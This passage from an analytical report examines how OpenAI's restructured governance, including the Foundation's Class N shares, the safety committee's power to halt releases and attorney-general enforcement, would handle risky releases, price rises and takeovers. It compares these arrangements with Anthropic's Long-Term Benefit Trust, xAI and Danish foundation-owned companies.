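| Delay a profitable but risky model | The mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases (paragraphs 8 to 11) | Either attorney general, if OpenAI released it for commercial reasons |
| Raise prices for poorer users | Delaware's ordinary duty to balance interests | Holders of at least 2% of the shares |
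| Accept a takeover | The Foundation's approval (paragraph 7) and 21 days' notice (paragraph 19) | Either attorney general, if the Foundation's directors neglected the mission; shareholders, over the company directors' conduct |

OpenAI faced a decision of the first kind in September 2026. Its *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, because it could find unknown flaws and exploit them across well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The committee had the right to block the release, and investors who sued over the delay would probably have lost because the directors must ignore investors' financial interests. But OpenAI had not yet specified in its safety framework what safeguards a Critical model needed, so the committee had no settled standard to apply.

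A delay would also hurt the Foundation financially. If halting a model cut OpenAI Group's value by 5%, the Foundation's stake would lose $6.5 billion of its October 2025 value, more than six times the Foundation's planned grants for 2026. Its warrant for extra shares, which pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold, gives it another reason to prefer speed, as Not For Private Gain warned. The committee's members must disregard these losses, which is hard for people who are also responsible for the Foundation's grants.

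The Foundation has much weaker formal control over prices. Suppose OpenAI Group raised its cheapest subscription in poor countries by $5 a month, and ten million people could no longer afford it. OpenAI promises broadly distributed benefits in its Charter, but the company's duty to publish the Charter does not make each of its principles binding. The Foundation could replace the company's directors, but that would be an extreme response to a price rise. It could also pay the difference, $600 million a year, but it would then be giving charitable money to its own company. An attorney general could in theory argue that the Foundation's directors were neglecting the mission by tolerating the price, but a court would probably defer to the directors.

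The Foundation's position is strongest against a takeover. A buyer who acquired all the other shares still could not appoint any directors. The main danger is that the Foundation would agree to a takeover, because its board may give up the Class N shares whenever it chooses, and most of the board's members also run the company. The attorneys general would then have 21 days to determine whether the directors had acted for the benefit of humanity or for the sale price.

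Class N shares also protect OpenAI's managers from being bought out. Not For Private Gain cites a *Financial Times* report that in February 2025, during Musk's bid, OpenAI considered giving the nonprofit special voting rights to block him. Managers may therefore support nonprofit control partly out of self-interest, and their support could weaken once they want a sale themselves.

### Enforcing a public benefit

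Without the Foundation and the agreements, only OpenAI Group's shareholders could have sued it for neglecting the mission. They would need to own 2% of an unlisted company, and investors that large usually hold shares to make money. Suing to make the company give more weight to the public would mean paying lawyers to reduce their own returns. They could also win very little, because a Delaware company's charter can protect directors from damages if they balance the interests badly but have no conflict of interest. Delaware's courts have decided hardly any cases about the duty to balance these interests, so it is unclear how badly directors would have to do so to breach it.

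The Foundation owns enough shares to bring such a suit itself. But nine of its 11 directors also serve on the company's board, so it would in effect be suing most of its own directors.

Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, told Fortune (2026) that it would be hard to hold either board accountable for safety because neither organisation's mission explicitly mentions it. The mission-only rule partly addresses this concern, since it separately names safety and security as matters on which directors cannot consider profit. But if two directors sincerely disagree about whether a release would benefit humanity, a judge would find little in the mission to help choose between them.

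### Anthropic's trust and xAI's abandoned status

Anthropic gave the power to choose directors to the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who do not run the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, though Anthropic chose the first five, including Christiano, who left in 2024. At first the Trust could elect only one director, but it can now generally elect a majority of the board. It elected Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

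When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it described a "failsafe" that would let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together have enough votes to do this. OpenAI Group's shareholders have no equivalent power over the Foundation's Class N shares.

The trustees are more independent than the Foundation's board in two ways. Neither they nor the Trust owns a stake in Anthropic, so neither loses money if the company delays a model. The trustees also do not sit on the company's board. But they have no committee with a standing right to halt a release. If Anthropic's directors wanted to release a dangerous model, the trustees could replace the directors they elect, but the model could be released before they did so.

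Anthropic's arrangement has no public enforcer comparable to the attorneys general. Anthropic said in 2023 that the company and certain long-standing groups of shareholders can enforce the trust agreement, but these are the parties whose interests the Trust is supposed to check. Anthropic's founders may well respect the Trust anyway, but outsiders have little means of making them do so.

Musk's xAI had no body like the OpenAI Foundation. It had given up its benefit-corporation status by May 2024, while Musk was accusing OpenAI in his first lawsuit of abandoning its mission, but outsiders did not learn this until 2025. Since 2020, Delaware has let companies give up public benefit status by an ordinary majority vote of their shareholders. OpenAI Group could not do this quietly, because the Foundation would have to approve the change of mission and give 21 days' notice.

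### Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Bosch

Charities in northern Europe have long controlled large companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 77% of the votes at the Danish drug maker but owns only about 28% of the shares, close to the OpenAI Foundation's 26%. The Carlsberg Foundation holds a similar position at the brewer. At Bosch, the German engineering company, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the shares but cannot vote them, while a separate trust has nearly all the votes and almost no claim on the profits.

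American examples are rare partly because, since 1969, tax law has generally barred a private foundation and its insiders from holding more than 20% of a company's voting shares. The OpenAI Foundation avoids this limit because it counts as a public charity. If it lost that status, it could be forced to give up some of its control.

Companies owned by foundations mostly do not perform badly, although economists expected them to because no owner profits personally from monitoring the managers. Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose found in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004) that foundation-owned companies listed on the Copenhagen stock exchange did at least as well as the other companies listed there. Thomsen and three colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that Danish foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less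 and survived longer.

In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They measured how separate each foundation's board was from the company's management, including whether the same people served on both boards. Companies whose foundations kept more distance were more profitable. The direction of causation is uncertain, since a foundation may interfere more when its company is in trouble. But the result gives some support to critics of OpenAI's overlapping boards, even if profit is all that matters.

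These foundations can also use their control. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation pushed for a much larger change to the company's board than its directors would accept. Seven of them, including the chair, agreed to leave, and the Foundation's own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over as chair of the company. The Foundation was trying to restore the company's commercial position after it lost ground to an American rival, so the dispute did not require a choice between profit and the charity's purpose.

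The comparison between Danish foundations and OpenAI needs care, partly because the Danish studies measured profits, borrowing and survival, which don't show whether a foundation would give up billions for its mission. Many of these foundations exist partly to keep their company strong, and that aim seldom conflicts with their charitable one. But OpenAI's mission could require it to hold back its best product.

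A second reason is that founders usually gave their foundations businesses that already made money from beer, insulin or car parts. Such a company can invest from its own profits and rarely has to negotiate with new investors. But when Carlsberg wanted to make a very large acquisition, its foundation changed its rules in 2007 so that it had to keep only a quarter of the shares, instead of most of them, along with most of the votes. OpenAI needs outside capital nearly every year, and every round gives investors another chance to ask for changes. The European evidence therefore shows that a charity can control a profitable company for generations, but it is much weaker evidence about a company that is still losing tens of billions of dollars.

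### Critics and defenders of the Foundation's control

Robert Weissman, co-president of the campaign group Public Citizen, called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no sign that the charity had ever made the company follow its values. He compared the Foundation to a corporate foundation that serves its company's interests, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. His claim was too strong even in October 2025, since the nonprofit had tried to impose its judgment two years earlier by dismissing Altman. Kolter's later testimony about delays weakens it further. But Weissman is right that formal control is poor evidence of real control, and the public has seen little real control.

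Not For Private Gain called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first plan but still described the restructuring as contrary to the charity's mission. Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder with no special powers, and the attorneys general would have lost nearly all oversight of the business. The charity still has less control than it had before 2025, when it managed the whole business and the mission came before profit in every decision. The mission now has that priority only in decisions about safety and security.

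The attorneys general may have gained in one respect, because they can now enforce specific promises in court. Previously they had to look for a general breach of the directors' duties. They are also entitled to meet members of the Foundation's board twice a year and the company's senior executives every quarter.

OpenAI argues that the Foundation and the company share one mission, so commercial success also pays for charitable work. Taylor called the arrangement "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". That claim is reasonable on paper, because neither Google DeepMind nor xAI has a charity that can halt a release, and Anthropic's trustees can act only through the directors. OpenAI could make it far more convincing by publishing the committee's contract and describing the two delays that Kolter mentioned.

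### What a stock market listing would change

A stock market listing would not by itself remove the Foundation's powers. Stock exchanges accept companies with special classes of share, as Anthropic's offering showed, and OpenAI Group could not weaken the Foundation's Class N rights without its approval. However, selling new ordinary shares would dilute the Foundation's 26% stake and make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors. If the stake fell to 15%, removing a director would take the votes of about 78% of the other shares, compared with 90% now.

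A stock market listing would also let many more shareholders sue over the balance between profit and the public benefit. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI sought in late 2026, a plaintiff needs $25 billion of shares while the company is unlisted, but would need only $2 million after a listing. Some of the new plaintiffs would be pension funds or charities that care about the mission, but others would complain that OpenAI was too generous to the public.

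Daily share prices would visibly raise the financial cost of safety decisions. If the committee halted a major model, the shares might fall the same morning, and directors would hear about it from thousands of employees and investors. The mission-only rule forbids directors to give this any weight, but it would be hard to prove in court that they had.

Public companies also have to disclose much more. A share prospectus would probably reveal the terms of the Foundation's warrant and more about who can overrule whom. If OpenAI then misled investors about its safety practices, those who lost money could sue and would have a strong financial motive to investigate. The extra information could considerably benefit the Foundation, whose real control depends on it. A listing would also let the Foundation sell shares more easily and depend less on the company's success.

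Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would not go public that year because of its work on safety. In *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, Stan (2026) noted that, for months, the listing had already been expected in 2027, and that earlier explanations concerned readiness and Altman's hope for a $1 trillion valuation. Safety may have become the main reason by September, after the Hugging Face attack. But because the expected date had not moved, the decision is weak evidence that OpenAI gave up money for its mission. Altman, rather than the Foundation's board, explained the decision to the public.
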